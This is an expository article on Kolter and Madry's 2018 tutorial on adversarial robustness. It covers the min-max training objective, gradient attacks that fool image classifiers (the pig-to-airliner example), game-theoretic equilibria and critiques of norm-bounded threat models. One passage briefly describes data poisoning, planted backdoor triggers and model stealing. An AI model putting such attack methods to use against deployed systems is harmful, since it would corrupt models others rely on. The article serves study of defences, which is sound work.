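# The Min-Max View of Adversarial Robustness in Kolter and Madry's 2018 NeurIPS Tutorial

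## The tutorial and the problem it addressed

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. Image classifiers mostly lack it. A change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct and confident prediction into a wrong and equally confident one. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Zico Kolter and Aleksander Madry gave a tutorial on the subject, "Adversarial Robustness: Theory and Practice", at the 2018 NeurIPS, one of the main yearly conferences on machine learning. They also wrote online notes for it, with runnable code.

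### The talk and the notes

The NeurIPS programme lists the tutorial for December 3, 2018, in Room 220 CD at the conference in Montreal. Packt Hub (2018), a trade site that covered the talk a day later, introduced Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief scientist of the Bosch AI center, and Madry as a researcher from MIT. Kolter has since become chair of the OpenAI board committee that has the final word on releasing new models, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

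In their slides for *Adversarial Robustness*, Madry and Kolter divided the tutorial into four parts. Madry opened with the problem and why it matters. Kolter covered the second part, on adversarial examples and verification (proving that no allowed change to an input can fool a given model), and the third, on training models that withstand attack. Madry covered the fourth, "Adversarial Robustness Beyond Security", which compared robust models with ordinary ones. In the NeurIPS abstract, the speakers had promised to emphasize verification and also to discuss robustness as a regularizer, something that keeps a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data.

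The notes have four chapters, each downloadable as a notebook that mixes text with code readers can run and change. The first is an introduction, and the second covers linear models, for which readers can find the worst possible attack by hand. The third covers the inner maximization, the adversary's search for the most damaging change to an input. The fourth covers the outer minimization, the trainer's search for parameters that keep the damage small. Kolter and Madry left the notes unfinished, and Madry's closing part of the talk has no chapter of its own.

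### Classifiers, losses and norms

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a score for each possible class. Its notation in the notes is hθ(x), where x is the input and θ is the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The prediction is the class with the highest probability.

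Training also needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss and written ℓ(hθ(x), y), where y is the correct label. The notes mostly use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.004 when that probability is 0.996, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 6.9 when it is 0.001.

Stochastic gradient descent is the usual way to bring the loss down. The program draws a small batch B of training examples and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Then it moves all the parameters a little in the opposite direction:

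θ := θ − (α / |B|) · Σ ∇θ ℓ(hθ(x), y)

The sum is over the examples (x, y) in the batch, |B| is the number of examples, and α is the step size. Training repeats this update many thousands of times, each time with a new batch.

The deep networks in the notes are stacks of layers. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes each result through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the ReLUs, the stack would be equivalent to one linear function. In the slide deck *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the student Jiaru Zhang covers the notes from the introduction through adversarial training and gives a small example, a network that connects 784 pixels to 200 ReLU units and those units to ten output scores. It has about 159,000 parameters. Convolutional networks, the common choice for images, need fewer parameters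 because they apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture.

The 784 pixels come from MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. Nearly all the experiments in the notes use MNIST because a network can learn it in minutes. CIFAR-10 is a harder dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Kolter and Madry use it mainly to warn that results on MNIST make the methods look better than they are.

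Defining an attack also requires deciding what counts as a small change. The perturbation δ is the list of amounts that the adversary adds to the pixels. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, up or down. If the adversary changes three pixels by 0.01, −0.03 and 0.02 and leaves the rest alone, the norm is 0.03. A limit ε on this norm therefore lets the adversary alter every pixel at once, as long as none changes by more than ε.

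### A pig, a wombat and an airliner

The notes open with a photograph of a pig. The classifier is ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. In Zhang's run of the example, the network gave the class "hog" a probability of 0.9961.

The attack adjusts the image's pixels and keeps the network's parameters fixed. It starts with δ at zero. At each step it computes the loss for the label "hog" on the altered picture x + δ, takes the gradient with respect to δ, and moves δ in the direction that increases the loss. It then clips every entry of δ to the range from −2/255 to 2/255. Pixel values in the example run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file stores each as one of 256 brightness levels, so each pixel can end up at most two levels from its original value, however many steps the attack takes. The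 code adds δ before the network rescales its input, which keeps the limit in units of brightness.

After thirty steps, the network classified the picture of a pig as a wombat with high confidence, although Zhang thought the altered photograph looked extremely similar to the original.

Nothing in this procedure aims at wombats. The program only pushes the picture away from "hog", and the wombat is where it happens to end up. For a targeted attack, in which the adversary picks the wrong answer in advance, the notes change the quantity to maximise:

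ℓ(hθ(x + δ), y) − ℓ(hθ(x + δ), y_target)

The first term raises the objective when the loss on the true label is high, and the second raises it when the loss on the chosen label is low. With cross-entropy, the expression simplifies to the network's raw score for the target minus its raw score for the true class. Zhang ran this version for 100 steps with "airliner" as the target, under the same limit of 2/255, and the network classified the pig as an airliner with high confidence.

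The attack uses the same optimiser that trains networks, with the sign of the loss reversed because the optimiser can only minimise. *Adversarial Examples*, a University of Toronto class notebook, likewise describes tuning the noise as very similar to tuning the weights of a network. A network is easy to train by gradients because its output responds smoothly enough to small adjustments, and the same property makes it easy to attack by gradients, at least for someone who has the parameters.

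Madry showed the audience a different run of the pig example, in which adding a noise pattern scaled by 0.005 moved the network from 91% "pig" to 99% "airliner". The slide noted that the noise was "NOT random". Random noise of that size would rarely do any harm, and Madry and Kolter compare the harmful pattern to a needle in a haystack. A standard test draws inputs at random and averages the results, which gives almost no information about a rare bad point close to each input. A model can therefore do very well in tests and fully meet the usual goal of training, yet have no robustness at all.

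The field therefore distinguishes two error rates. Clean error is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model gets wrong. Robust error is the share of test inputs for which at least one allowed perturbation makes the model wrong. The pig photograph counts toward ResNet50's robust error at ε = 2/255 but not toward its clean error. Robust error can never be lower than clean error, because the adversary can always leave the input unchanged. It is also much harder to measure. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that input, but after a failed attack, a better one might still succeed. Running an attack over a whole test set therefore gives only a lower bound on robust error.

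Because of that asymmetry, defences that looked good against existing attacks were already failing against later ones by 2018. A security lecture at MIT that year described an "arms race" in which researchers proposed a defence, such as defensive distillation, and others soon got past it with a retuned attack.

### Earlier work

Madry's slides trace the subject back to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and Lowd and Meek in 2005, who studied how spammers get past filters, for instance by adding innocent words to their emails. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research from such work on simpler learners to deep networks. In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for images and found that examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on different data. Goodfellow,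 Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear classifiers are vulnerable too, contrary to the common view that this was a flaw of deep networks in particular.

Theorists are still trying to establish how general the weakness is. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt.

### Why the speakers thought it mattered

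Madry began the talk with the success of machine learning on ImageNet, where the error of the best systems had fallen below that of humans, and asked what this result means. Performance is usually measured as the fraction of mistakes on test data that resemble the training data, but models in use receive inputs from other distributions. Some of the failures Madry showed do not require carefully computed noise. Engstrom and colleagues had found in 2018 that rotating and shifting a picture is enough to fool the best vision models, and adding rotated and shifted copies to the training data did not seem to fix this.

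The slides give three reasons for concern, under the headings security, safety and "ML Alignment". For security, Madry cited eyeglasses by Sharif and colleagues that fool face recognition, and recordings by Carlini and Wagner that people cannot understand but a speech system treats as commands. The safety example was about driving. Packt Hub described it as a Tesla that steers over a road divider, forcing the driver to take over, while the system registers no error. The alignment heading has only one line under it, on the need to understand the "failure modes" of machine learning.

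The case for adversarial robustness is strongest in security, where a real opponent has a motive to search for rare inputs that cause failure. The Tesla failed without anyone tampering with its view of the road, on an input that its makers had presumably not prepared it for. A low robust error at ε = 2/255 would not by itself have prevented that. The examples are connected more by a way of thinking than by a common mechanism. Madry urged the audience to treat adversarial tests as stress tests and to adopt "more of a worst-case mindset" in general.

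### What they left aside

Adversarial examples are attacks on a trained model in use. Madry also described ways an adversary can interfere earlier or with less access, then set them aside for the rest of the tutorial.

In data poisoning, the adversary plants bad examples in the training data. Deep learning needs so much data that its users cannot be selective about its sources. The classic attack leaves accuracy on the training set intact but worsens performance on new inputs. Madry thought deep networks were less prone to this than older methods, possibly because they can memorise the bad examples without letting them affect much else. Madry was more worried about subtler attacks. Koh and Liang had shown in 2017 that one poisoned training input can change the predictions on many test inputs. Gu and colleagues, and Madry's own group, had planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that give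 the adversary almost total control over a model's output.

Keeping a model behind an online service, where customers can send inputs and see predictions but not the parameters, does not solve the problem either. Kolter and Madry answer "In short: No" on their slide about whether limited access gives security. An adversary can use the predictions from repeated queries to construct adversarial examples, which is a black-box attack, or to rebuild a working copy of the model, which is called model stealing. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated model stealing in 2016.

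Madry condensed all this into three mock commandments: do not train on data you don't fully trust, do not let anyone you don't completely trust use your model or see its outputs, and do not fully trust its predictions. Few companies could follow the second and stay in business. The tutorial addresses the third and mostly assumes that the adversary knows every parameter of the model. Madry and Kolter postponed the question of which changes to an input the adversary should be allowed to make, though they called it important. In their slides they mention rotations, shifts and changes to the features that another network extracts from the image, and invite the audience to add whatever perturbation they need. They then settled on changes that are small in a norm, arguing that a model has to cope with those in any case.

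## One formula for attack and defence

An attacker adjusts δ to raise the loss, and a trainer adjusts θ to lower it. Kolter and Madry put both into one expression, the min-max objective, and build the rest of the notes on it. In the notation that Zhang copies from the notes, training a robust classifier means solving

minθ (1/|D|) · Σ maxδ∈Δ ℓ(hθ(x + δ), y)

D is the training set, |D| is its number of examples, and the sum runs over those examples (x, y). The perturbation set Δ contains every change the adversary may make, for example every δ with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε. The inner maximum is over these allowed changes and gives the worst case for one example. The sum divided by |D| averages these worst cases, and the outer minimum is over the parameters, to make that average as small as possible. If Δ contains only the zero perturbation, the problem is ordinary training.

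Suppose there are two training images and two candidate models. Model A has losses of 0.02 and 0.04 on the original images, but an adversary can raise them to 5 and 3. Model B has losses of 0.2 and 0.3, which an adversary can raise only to 0.5 and 0.6. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the original images, which is lower for A (0.03 against 0.25), while the min-max objective minimises the average loss under attack, which is lower for B (0.55 against 4).

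If the inner maximum of the cross-entropy loss is below 0.69 for some image, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed change, so nothing in Δ can fool the model on that image. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from this guarantee and then looked for a training method that would deliver it. They also warned that solving the min-max problem is not enough, because the smallest loss that training can reach for a given Δ depends on the architecture, and even the best parameters of a small network may leave that loss high. Cross-entropy is also only a stand-in for the error rate, which causes some trouble in adversarial training.

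### From uncertain data to adversaries

The min-max form is much older than deep learning. Madry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Madry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) cite the 2009 textbook *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. Robust optimization deals with unreliable data and needs no opponent. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) explains robust optimization with a linear program, in which a planner chooses x to minimise a cost cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b. The numbers in A, b and c often come from measurements, and a slight error in them can make the best plan expensive or impossible to carry out. The robust planner therefore specifies the set of values the data might take, called the uncertainty set, without assigning them probabilities,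 and picks the plan that does best under the worst of them. The tutorial's Δ is an uncertainty set for the pixels of one image.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found that a very common classifier had been solving a robust problem all along. A support vector machine is a linear classifier with weights w and a constant b. Training minimises the sum of the hinge losses, max(1 − y(wᵀx + b), 0), plus a penalty on the size of w. The usual reason for the penalty is that it keeps the classifier simple. Xu and colleagues proved that, when no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, the penalised problem is equivalent to a min-max problem without the penalty, in which an adversary moves the training points by a total distance of at most c:

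max Σ max(1 − yᵢ(wᵀ(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b), 0) = c‖w‖* + Σ max(1 − yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b), 0)

The outer maximum on the left is over all δ₁, …, δₘ whose norms add up to at most c. The dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest change in wᵀδ that a perturbation of norm 1 can cause. Moving a point by δ therefore raises its hinge loss by at most ‖δ‖ · ‖w‖*, and all the perturbations together can add at most c‖w‖*. Because the data are not separable, at least one point lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Pushing that point further to the wrong side always raises its loss, so an adversary can add exactly c‖w‖* by applying a perturbation of norm c to that point alone.

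This adversary has one budget for all the examples, whereas the tutorial's has a separate budget of ε for each. Earlier work on robust classification had also used separate budgets, and Xu and colleagues called the resulting solutions "overly conservative" because they guard against the worst disturbance of many samples at once. That is a good argument about measurement noise, which rarely pushes every sample in its worst direction. It is weaker when someone attacks a finished model, because the attacker can alter each image by up to ε, however much the others have been altered.

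Shaham and colleagues wrote the objective for neural networks, with an uncertainty set around each training point. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already described training on adversarial examples informally as a min-max problem, and Shaham and colleagues derived that method as a variant of their own. They considered the exact inner maximum intractable, so their algorithm takes one step on the input to raise the loss and one step on the parameters to lower it. They expected this to take about twice as long as ordinary training. The step on the input depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞ it changes every pixel by the same amount, while under ℓ1, which limits the total size of the changes, it alters only the one or few pixels with the largest gradient. In an earlier talk, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Madry credited both the paper by Shaham and colleagues and one by Huang and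 colleagues from the same year.

The contribution of Madry and colleagues in 2017 was to interpret the existing formula as a security guarantee and to fit known attacks and defences into it. They also gave experimental evidence that repeated gradient steps get close enough to the inner maximum for training to work.

### Below, at and above the maximum

For a trained network and one image, the inner maximum M is the highest loss that any perturbation δ in Δ can cause. An attack finds one such δ, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on M. FGSM finds δ with a single gradient step and PGD with many. An exact solver finds M itself. For ReLU networks, it uses integer programming to search over which units are on or off, which is slow. A relaxation replaces the network with an easier problem that allows every output the network could produce under attack and some it could not, so the maximum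 of the easier problem is an upper bound on M.

The same holds for error rates. Suppose an attack produces errors on 120 of 1,000 test images, counting those the model already got wrong, and a relaxation proves 700 images safe. The robust error is then between 12% and 30%. A better attack might produce errors on some of the 180 undecided images, and a tighter relaxation or an exact solver might prove others safe.

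Each way of handling the inner problem suggests a way of training. In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the fourth chapter of the notes, Kolter and Madry rule out solving the problem exactly, because that would mean solving an integer program for every example on every pass through the data. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss at the points an attack finds, and certified training lowers an upper bound. If the upper bound falls below some value, M is below it too, whereas a fall in the loss under attack can mean either that M has fallen or that the attack now works badly on the network. Kolter and Madry nevertheless found that adversarial training gave better models in practice, both on clean inputs and against the best attacks they had.

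Zhang's slides present every attack and defence as an approximate solution of the inner or the outer problem. Madry and colleagues claimed this only for most earlier work, which is safer. The attack that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 has no fixed Δ. It minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss on a chosen wrong label, but it is easy to translate into the tutorial's terms. Defences that try to detect and reject adversarial inputs fit the formula less well, because its classifier must always output a label. The formula does not cover data poisoning or model stealing.

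### The order of play

The maximum is inside the minimum, so the adversary moves second and can tailor the attack to the model's parameters. A small game shows how much this order matters. The trainer and the adversary each pick A or B, and the numbers are the trainer's loss.

| | Adversary picks A | Adversary picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer picks A | 1 | 0 |
| Trainer picks B | 0 | 1 |

If the trainer goes first, the adversary copies the choice and the loss is 1, which is the min-max value. If the adversary goes first, the trainer picks the other letter and the loss is 0, which is the max-min value. Yu (2022) explains in *Minimax*, course notes from the University of Waterloo, that moving second can never hurt, so max-min is at most min-max in every game of this kind.

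*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that any attack which ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so a defender can collect samples from it and train on them. Several proposed detectors of adversarial examples depended on this advantage, though this was often left unstated. Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these detectors with attacks designed specifically against them.

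Madry and colleagues call their objective a "saddle point problem", a name that promises more than "min-max" does. Write f(θ, δ) for the loss when the trainer chooses θ and the adversary chooses δ. A pair (θ*, δ*) is a saddle point if, for every θ and every allowed δ,

f(θ*, δ) ≤ f(θ*, δ*) ≤ f(θ, δ*)

Neither side can then gain by changing only its own choice, and game theorists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium. No cell in the table qualifies, because the trainer would leave any cell with a 1 and the adversary any cell with a 0. Yu proves that wherever a saddle point exists, min-max and max-min are equal, so the order of play does not matter. The classical theorems that guarantee this equality (from von Neumann in 1928 to Sion in 1958) require roughly that the loss be bowl-shaped in the trainer's choice and dome-shaped in the adversary's. A deep network's loss has neither shape,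 but the security guarantee still holds because it requires only a low min-max value, even if the trainer could have done better by moving second.

The missing saddle point matters more for algorithms. A trainer might repeatedly collect adversarial examples, retrain fully on them and attack the new model. In the table, the trainer would switch between A and B forever, with the adversary copying each choice. This procedure may not converge even when a saddle point exists. In Yu's example, the loss is w·z, with both numbers between −1 and 1, and the saddle point is at (0, 0). Players who take turns giving their best reply jump between the extremes and never reach it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that the same can happen with a linear classifier, in a game whose equilibrium is a classifier that ignores all the non-robust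 features.

The procedure in the notes computes a fresh attack before every small parameter update, an approach that comes from Danskin's theorem on the gradient of a maximum. This is closer to lowering the worst-case loss directly, but in the experiments in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, standard adversarial training also failed to converge.

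### Letting the classifier toss a coin

Suppose the trainer in the table's game can randomise, picking A with probability p, and the adversary knows p but not the result of the draw. The expected loss is p if the adversary picks A and 1 − p if the adversary picks B. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 1/2, where both are 1/2. An adversary who goes first and picks A or B with equal probability also guarantees an expected loss of 1/2. Min-max and max-min are therefore both 1/2, and the two players' even random choices form a saddle point.

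Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give a version with data. Half of the points have the label −1 and all lie at 0. The other half have the label +1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The adversary can move each point by at most 1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −1/2, the other only to the right of 1/2. Each misclassifies a quarter of the points without an attack and all of them under attack. If a coin toss decides which classifier is used, moving a point at 0 left or right causes an error only half the time, and the risk under attack falls from 1 to 3/4. If the adversary also tosses a coin to choose the direction for each of those points, neither side can improve by changing its strategy.

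Meunier and colleagues went on to prove that min-max and max-min are equal when the trainer may use any probability mix of classifiers. Approximate equilibria therefore exist, but an exact one may not, because there may be no best mix. The theorem requires a bounded loss, such as the count of errors. Cross-entropy can grow without limit, so it would need a cap.

In their example, however, randomising helped only because the trainer had just two classifiers to choose from. A classifier that always answers −1 is wrong on exactly half of the points whatever the adversary does, so this fixed rule has a lower error than the coin toss (1/2 against 3/4). *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) similarly proves that an equilibrium exists even if the classifier does not randomise, provided that it may use practically any region of the input space as its decision region, which no real network can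 do.

A change to the adversary can destroy such an equilibrium. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) adds a small penalty for perturbing points. Without the penalty, the adversary loses nothing by pushing every point towards the decision boundary, and in a simple case with two bell curves the best boundary then stays where it was, which is a trivial equilibrium. With the penalty, the adversary moves only the points that can cross, which empties a strip along the boundary of one class. The trainer's best reply is to assign that strip to the other class, and the original attack is then no longer the adversary's best. The paper proves that no pair of fixed strategies is stable in this game and that some mixture of classifiers beats any single classifier.

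On CIFAR-10, their mixture kept 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Both figures are upper estimates, since a stronger attack could lower them. Randomising also protects only if the adversary can neither see the draw nor try again. If an altered image gets past the classifier half the time and each attempt brings a new draw, at least one of five attempts succeeds with a probability of about 97%. The networks in the notes do not randomise, so the assumption that the adversary moves second is right for them.

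### Which changes should count

Everything so far holds for any Δ. Zhang explains that Δ should ideally contain every perturbation that leaves the picture looking the same to a person. Kolter and Madry concede in the fourth chapter that this set is "extremely hard to characterize", and they work with norm balls, which contain all perturbations up to a given size. The MIT lecture notes call the choice of Δ "domain-specific" and say it requires careful thought about the problem, but they also use the ℓ∞ ball.

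Five months before the tutorial, Gilmer and colleagues had criticised this habit. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, under which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may add a perturbation of limited norm. They then looked for a real system whose attackers had to follow these rules, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but can crop the video obviously because viewers do not mind. A spammer writes the whole message from scratch and only needs to keep the advertisement in it. A thief with a stolen phone can show anything to its face recognition. The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the wind already knocks signs down, and that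 an attacker could do the same or put a bag over the sign.

They also argued that norms measure the wrong thing. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. To show the kinds of attacks that a defence built for the standard rules can miss, they tested the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, which was then the best defence on that dataset and had not been broken for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They then changed only background pixels, by any amount, so that the digit stayed readable, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. Fooling the network by drawing a random line across the image was nearly as easy. It took a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the network.

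In the simplest attack in the paper, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that raises the error rate on clean inputs makes this attack easier, and many of the defences they reviewed raised that rate.

Madry and Kolter reply that a model has to cope with small norm perturbations in any case, and this is logically sound. If one perturbation set contains another, the maximum loss over the larger set is at least as high as over the smaller one. Any realistic Δ surely includes changes that nobody can see, so a model that fails on those fails on the realistic set too. Robustness to small norm perturbations is therefore a minimum requirement, but the argument does not show that meeting it should come first, or that it is worth a higher clean error when attackers have easier options. It also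 gives no reason to expect that a model that meets the requirement will resist larger changes, and Kolter and Madry do not claim that it will. They write that testing a model on perturbations outside the set it was trained for is "not really relevant", except perhaps out of curiosity, and that anyone who wants wider protection has to define a wider set and train on it. Gilmer and colleagues think the test outside the set is the one that matters for security.

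Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, partly disagreed with it in the paper. He thought that an attacker cares less about how many errors a model makes than about how easy they are to find and repeat. FGSM finds errors almost every time on most undefended models, even though those errors occupy no volume in the space of inputs. Goodfellow proposed choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker of the assumed kind. Another model, trained with PGD, was never the best choice. Goodfellow also defended small-norm research as basic science that might help security later. That is the better defence of the tutorial's choice, because a norm ball is simple enough to analyse mathematically. With a linear classifier, the inner maximum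 even has an exact formula.

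## Linear models, where the worst case has a formula

The second chapter of the notes deals with a linear classifier that tells two classes apart. The classifier computes wᵀx + b, where w contains one weight per pixel and b is a constant. It predicts the class +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. Multiplying the result by the correct label y gives the margin, y(wᵀx + b), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. Training minimises the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes:

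L(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin

### Finding the worst perturbation

Zhang follows the derivation in the notes. The loss L falls as the margin rises, so the most damaging perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most. Adding δ to the image changes the margin to

y(wᵀx + b) + y·wᵀδ

Only the last term depends on δ. It is a sum with one term, y·wᵢ·δᵢ, for each pixel. Under an ℓ∞ limit the adversary can choose every δᵢ between −ε and ε without regard to the others, and so can minimise each term separately. If y is +1, that means lowering the pixels with positive weights by ε and raising the pixels with negative weights by ε. If y is −1, the directions are reversed. In one line,

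δ* = −yε · sign(w)

Each term then equals −ε|wᵢ|, and together they come to −ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The inner maximum is therefore

max L(y(wᵀ(x + δ) + b)) = L(y(wᵀx + b) − ε‖w‖₁), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Suppose an image has three pixels, x = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2), and label +1, and the classifier has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0. The margin is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the classifier labels the image correctly. With ε = 0.2, the worst perturbation is (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2). Since ‖w‖₁ = 3.5, the margin falls by 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7 to −0.1, and the predicted label flips. The loss rises from 0.44 to 0.74.

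The formula can also be used to check whether an image is safe without running an attack. If the margin is greater than ε‖w‖₁, no allowed perturbation can fool the classifier. In the example, the adversary needs an ε of at least 0.6/3.5, or about 0.17. For a linear classifier, the best attack succeeds on every image that can't be proven safe, so the robust error is known exactly.

δ* does not depend on the image x, so the same pattern is the worst perturbation for every image in one class, and its negative is the worst for every image in the other.

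### Other norms

If a different norm limits δ, only the norm of w in the formula changes. The worst perturbation of size ε lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm, as in Xu and colleagues' result on support vector machines. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, as in the derivation.

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, and it is its own dual. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that lowers wᵀδ most points directly away from w. The worst perturbation is therefore δ* = −yε·w/‖w‖₂, which changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. Under an ℓ1 limit, the adversary does best by spending the whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight. The three-pixel example comes out differently under each limit:

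| Limit on δ | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.2 | 3.5 | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | −0.1 |
| ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.2 | 2.29 | (−0.17, 0.09, −0.04) | 0.14 |
| ‖δ‖₁ ≤ 0.2 | 2 | (−0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2 |

Only the ℓ∞ adversary flips the label, because the same limit allows larger perturbations under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. The difference grows with the number of pixels. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.2 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 5.6.

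This growth is the core of the explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a classifier has n weights with an average size of m, an ℓ∞ perturbation can shift its output by up to εmn, which increases with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. If all 784 weights have a size of 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the worst perturbation shifts the output by 7.84. If the sign of each pixel's change is random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is only 0.28, 28 times smaller, which is why random noise rarely does harm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a logistic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and adversarial perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

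### A penalty inside the loss

Since the inner maximum has a formula, the min-max problem becomes a plain minimisation over w and b:

min (1/|D|) · Σ L(y(wᵀx + b) − ε‖w‖₁)

This resembles ℓ1 regularisation, a common technique that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average loss to keep the weights small. That penalty raises the loss at a constant rate λ as ‖w‖₁ grows. Here the penalty is inside L, so the rate varies between examples. For each example, it is ε times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class under attack. If the margin under attack is 5, that probability is 0.7% and the penalty has almost no effect. The probability is 52% at a margin of −0.1 and 95% at −3.

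Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that adversarial training can stop penalising a model once it is confident enough, but makes matters worse for a model that already underfits. They considered ordinary ℓ1 regularisation more pessimistic because its penalty never switches off. When they trained networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, while an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data.

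Robust training controls the proportions among the weights, but the inner penalty does not limit their overall size either. Doubling w and b doubles both the margin and ε‖w‖₁. If every training image has a positive margin under attack, scaling up w and b together brings the loss ever closer to zero.

A pixel helps the classifier only if its brightness differs between the classes. The adversary can raise it by ε in one class and lower it by ε in the other, which closes any gap of up to 2ε. Robust training therefore pushes a pixel's weight towards zero if its average brightness differs between the classes by less than 2ε, or 0.4 when ε = 0.2. Images that are hard to classify count for more in these averages.

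The derivation works for any loss that never increases with the margin, including the hinge loss of support vector machines. If each example has its own budget ε, the robust hinge loss is max(1 − y(wᵀx + b) + ε‖w‖*, 0), with the penalty inside the maximum. The penalty becomes a separate term outside the maximum when all examples share a single budget, as Xu and colleagues assumed.

### Zeros and ones

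The notes test this on the zeros and ones in MNIST, with ε = 0.2. The measurements here come from Zhang's 2020 rerun of the experiment. After ten passes through the training data, the ordinary linear classifier got only two test images wrong. The worst perturbation looked roughly like a white 0 combined with a black 1. It visibly changed the digits, though Zhang did not think the altered images would fool a person.

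Zhang reported that the error rose from 0.0002 to 0.1872 under attack. Zhang added that the original tutorial reports a larger increase, which the rerun did not reproduce.

The code suggests that the attack did work and that the error rate has the wrong denominator. The program divides the number of mistakes by `len(loader.dataset)`, the number of images in the underlying dataset. The slides omit the lines that load the zeros and ones, but a later line uses a list of positions to pick them out of that dataset, which is necessary only if the other digits are still in it. The program therefore appears to have divided by all 10,000 MNIST test images, although only 2,115 of them are zeros or ones. The clean error rate of 0.0002 fits this reading, since it is exactly two mistakes in 10,000, whereas two in 2,115 would be about 0.0009.

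If so, 0.1872 stands for 1,872 mistakes, and the true error under attack was about 88.5%. Even a classifier that got every zero and one wrong would have scored only 0.2115. The same correction applies to the robust classifier, for which Zhang reported an error of 0.0045 under attack and nine mistakes on clean images:

| Training | Mistakes on clean images | Mistakes under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 (0.09%) | 1,872 (88.5%) |
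| Robust | 9 (0.4%) | 45 (2.1%) |

The wrong denominator did not affect training, because the updates use the loss averaged over each batch. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* also divides by `len(loader.dataset)`, but its experiments use all ten digits, so the result is right.

The software company Scalac's blog post *How can we make Machine Learning safer and more stable?* supports the higher figure. It describes the same task with the hinge loss, where a strong enough attack reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to around zero. That classifier also had extremely high confidence in its wrong answers, whereas the robust classifiers tended to have low confidence when an attack made them wrong. The robust classifiers had dropped many of the weak weights.

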